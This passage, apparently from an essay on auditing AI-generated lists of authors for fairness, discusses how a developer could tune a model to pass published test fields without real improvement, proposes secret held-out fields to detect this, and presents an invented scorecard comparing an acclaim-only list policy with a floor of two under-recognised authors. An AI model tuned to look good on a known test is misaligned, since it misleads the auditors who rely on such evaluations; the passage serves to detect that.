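A company that has seen the fifty fields could also tune its model to improve those lists without improving any others. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk. NIST has launched a programme that tests models on data they haven't seen, starting with models that handle images, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

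For lists, the auditor could publish the method and half the fields, and keep the other half secret. If 98 percent of lists in the published fields met the floor but only 60 percent in the secret ones did, the developer would probably have tuned the model to the test.

### An illustrative scorecard

This invented scorecard compares two policies on the pool of 100 authors. The first always lists the ten most acclaimed authors, who are all from A because critics undervalue B. The second lists the eight most acclaimed A authors and fills fifth and tenth place with two B authors, picked at random each time from B's four most acclaimed. Merit is evenly spread between 0 and 1 in both groups, and critics rank the authors correctly within each group. The reader results are made up, and the other figures follow from these assumptions.

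| Measure | Acclaim | Floor of two B authors |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 100% | 100% |
| B's share of names | 0% | 20% |
| B's share of exposure | 0% | 15% |
| Distance from the recorded pool (20% B) | 0.20 | 0 |
| Distance from the population (50% B) | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Distance from a critics' canon (5% B) | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Different authors over many answers | 10 | 12 |
| Average overlap between two answers | 100% | 82% |
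| Answers with the same first author | 100% | 100% |
| Expected total merit | 9.32 | 9.32 |
| Reader satisfaction, out of 5 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Readers with a false belief about B's past opportunities | 34% | 29% |
| Does the heading "the ten most acclaimed authors" fit? | Yes | No |

The floor brings the list closer to the pool and the population but takes it further from the canon. Always naming B's best two authors would raise expected merit to 9.41, but drawing from the best four gives up that gain for more variety. B never gets first place, so a user who asked for only one name would always get an A author. A developer that has promised to report acclaim can keep that promise only by using the first policy. If it has promised a floor of two, it should use the second and change the heading to "Ten acclaimed authors, including at least two from B".
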